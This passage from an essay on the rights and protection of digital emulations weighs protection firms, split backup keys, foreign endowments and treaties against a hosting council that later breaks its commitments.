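Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, suggested that emulations should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that ordinary, fallible people would still have to enforce this. He would rather have firms compete to protect emulations, or let emulations choose their citizenship, so that a badly treated person could take her money elsewhere. If uploading preserves identity, people could sign up with a protection firm before the scan. Even someone who refused uploading might sign up, in case the council scanned her anyway.

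Competition would weaken the second condition, because she would no longer depend on a single supplier. But emulations on subsistence wages couldn't pay for protection, and the infants couldn't choose a firm. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of animal emulations and keep part of the damages, which might work for infants too. She also couldn't switch firms unless her current host let her go, so a court or state would have to force it to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours exploring rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could help digital people take over. That risk is small for residents who run at normal speed as single copies.

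Storing backups with outside hosts adds a risk, because each backup could be stolen. Suppose each of three hosts has a 1 per cent chance per year of turning malicious. If all three hold a full copy of a resident, the chance that at least one misuses it in a given year is about 3 per cent. Cryptographers can instead split the key to a backup so that unlocking it takes any two of the hosts. If the hosts turn malicious independently, the chance that two do so in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. Splitting the key protects only the stored version, so whoever runs the resident can still access the running one unless the hardware prevents it.

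### When the council changes its mind

Suppose 55 of the 100 council members support all these protections. After a recession, ten of them decide that the residents cost too much, and the council votes 55 to 45 to stop honouring its commitments.

| Protection | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A promise of decent treatment | The council repeals it |
| Assessors and inspectors chosen by the council | It replaces them |
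| Votes and vetoes for residents | They hold only if somebody can make the council obey them |
| Hardware that residents own in the council's building | The council seizes it or cuts the power |
| Endowments, hardware and keys abroad | They survive if the host state stays willing |
| A jointly built enforcer | It survives if it has no hidden flaw and controls something the council needs |

Legal protections are worth having even if the council later breaks them. If it has to break its own law, the 45 dissenters can take it to court, and a neighbouring state has a reason to step in. But the neighbour may lose interest, as the North did after the American Civil War. The residents could reduce this risk by having the council deposit $1 billion abroad while it is still friendly. If the council broke the agreement, the money would go to the residents to pay their running costs elsewhere.

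Help would also have to arrive in time. The council could switch off 10,000 emulations in a few seconds, and a rescuer would find only the backups the council couldn't reach. Uploading the refusers would take longer. If the council has one scanner that can process 20 people a day, forcibly scanning all 6,000 would take 300 days, during which some could cross the border and others could hide. A treaty that limited the number of scanners would protect the refusers even if nobody on the council cared about them any more.
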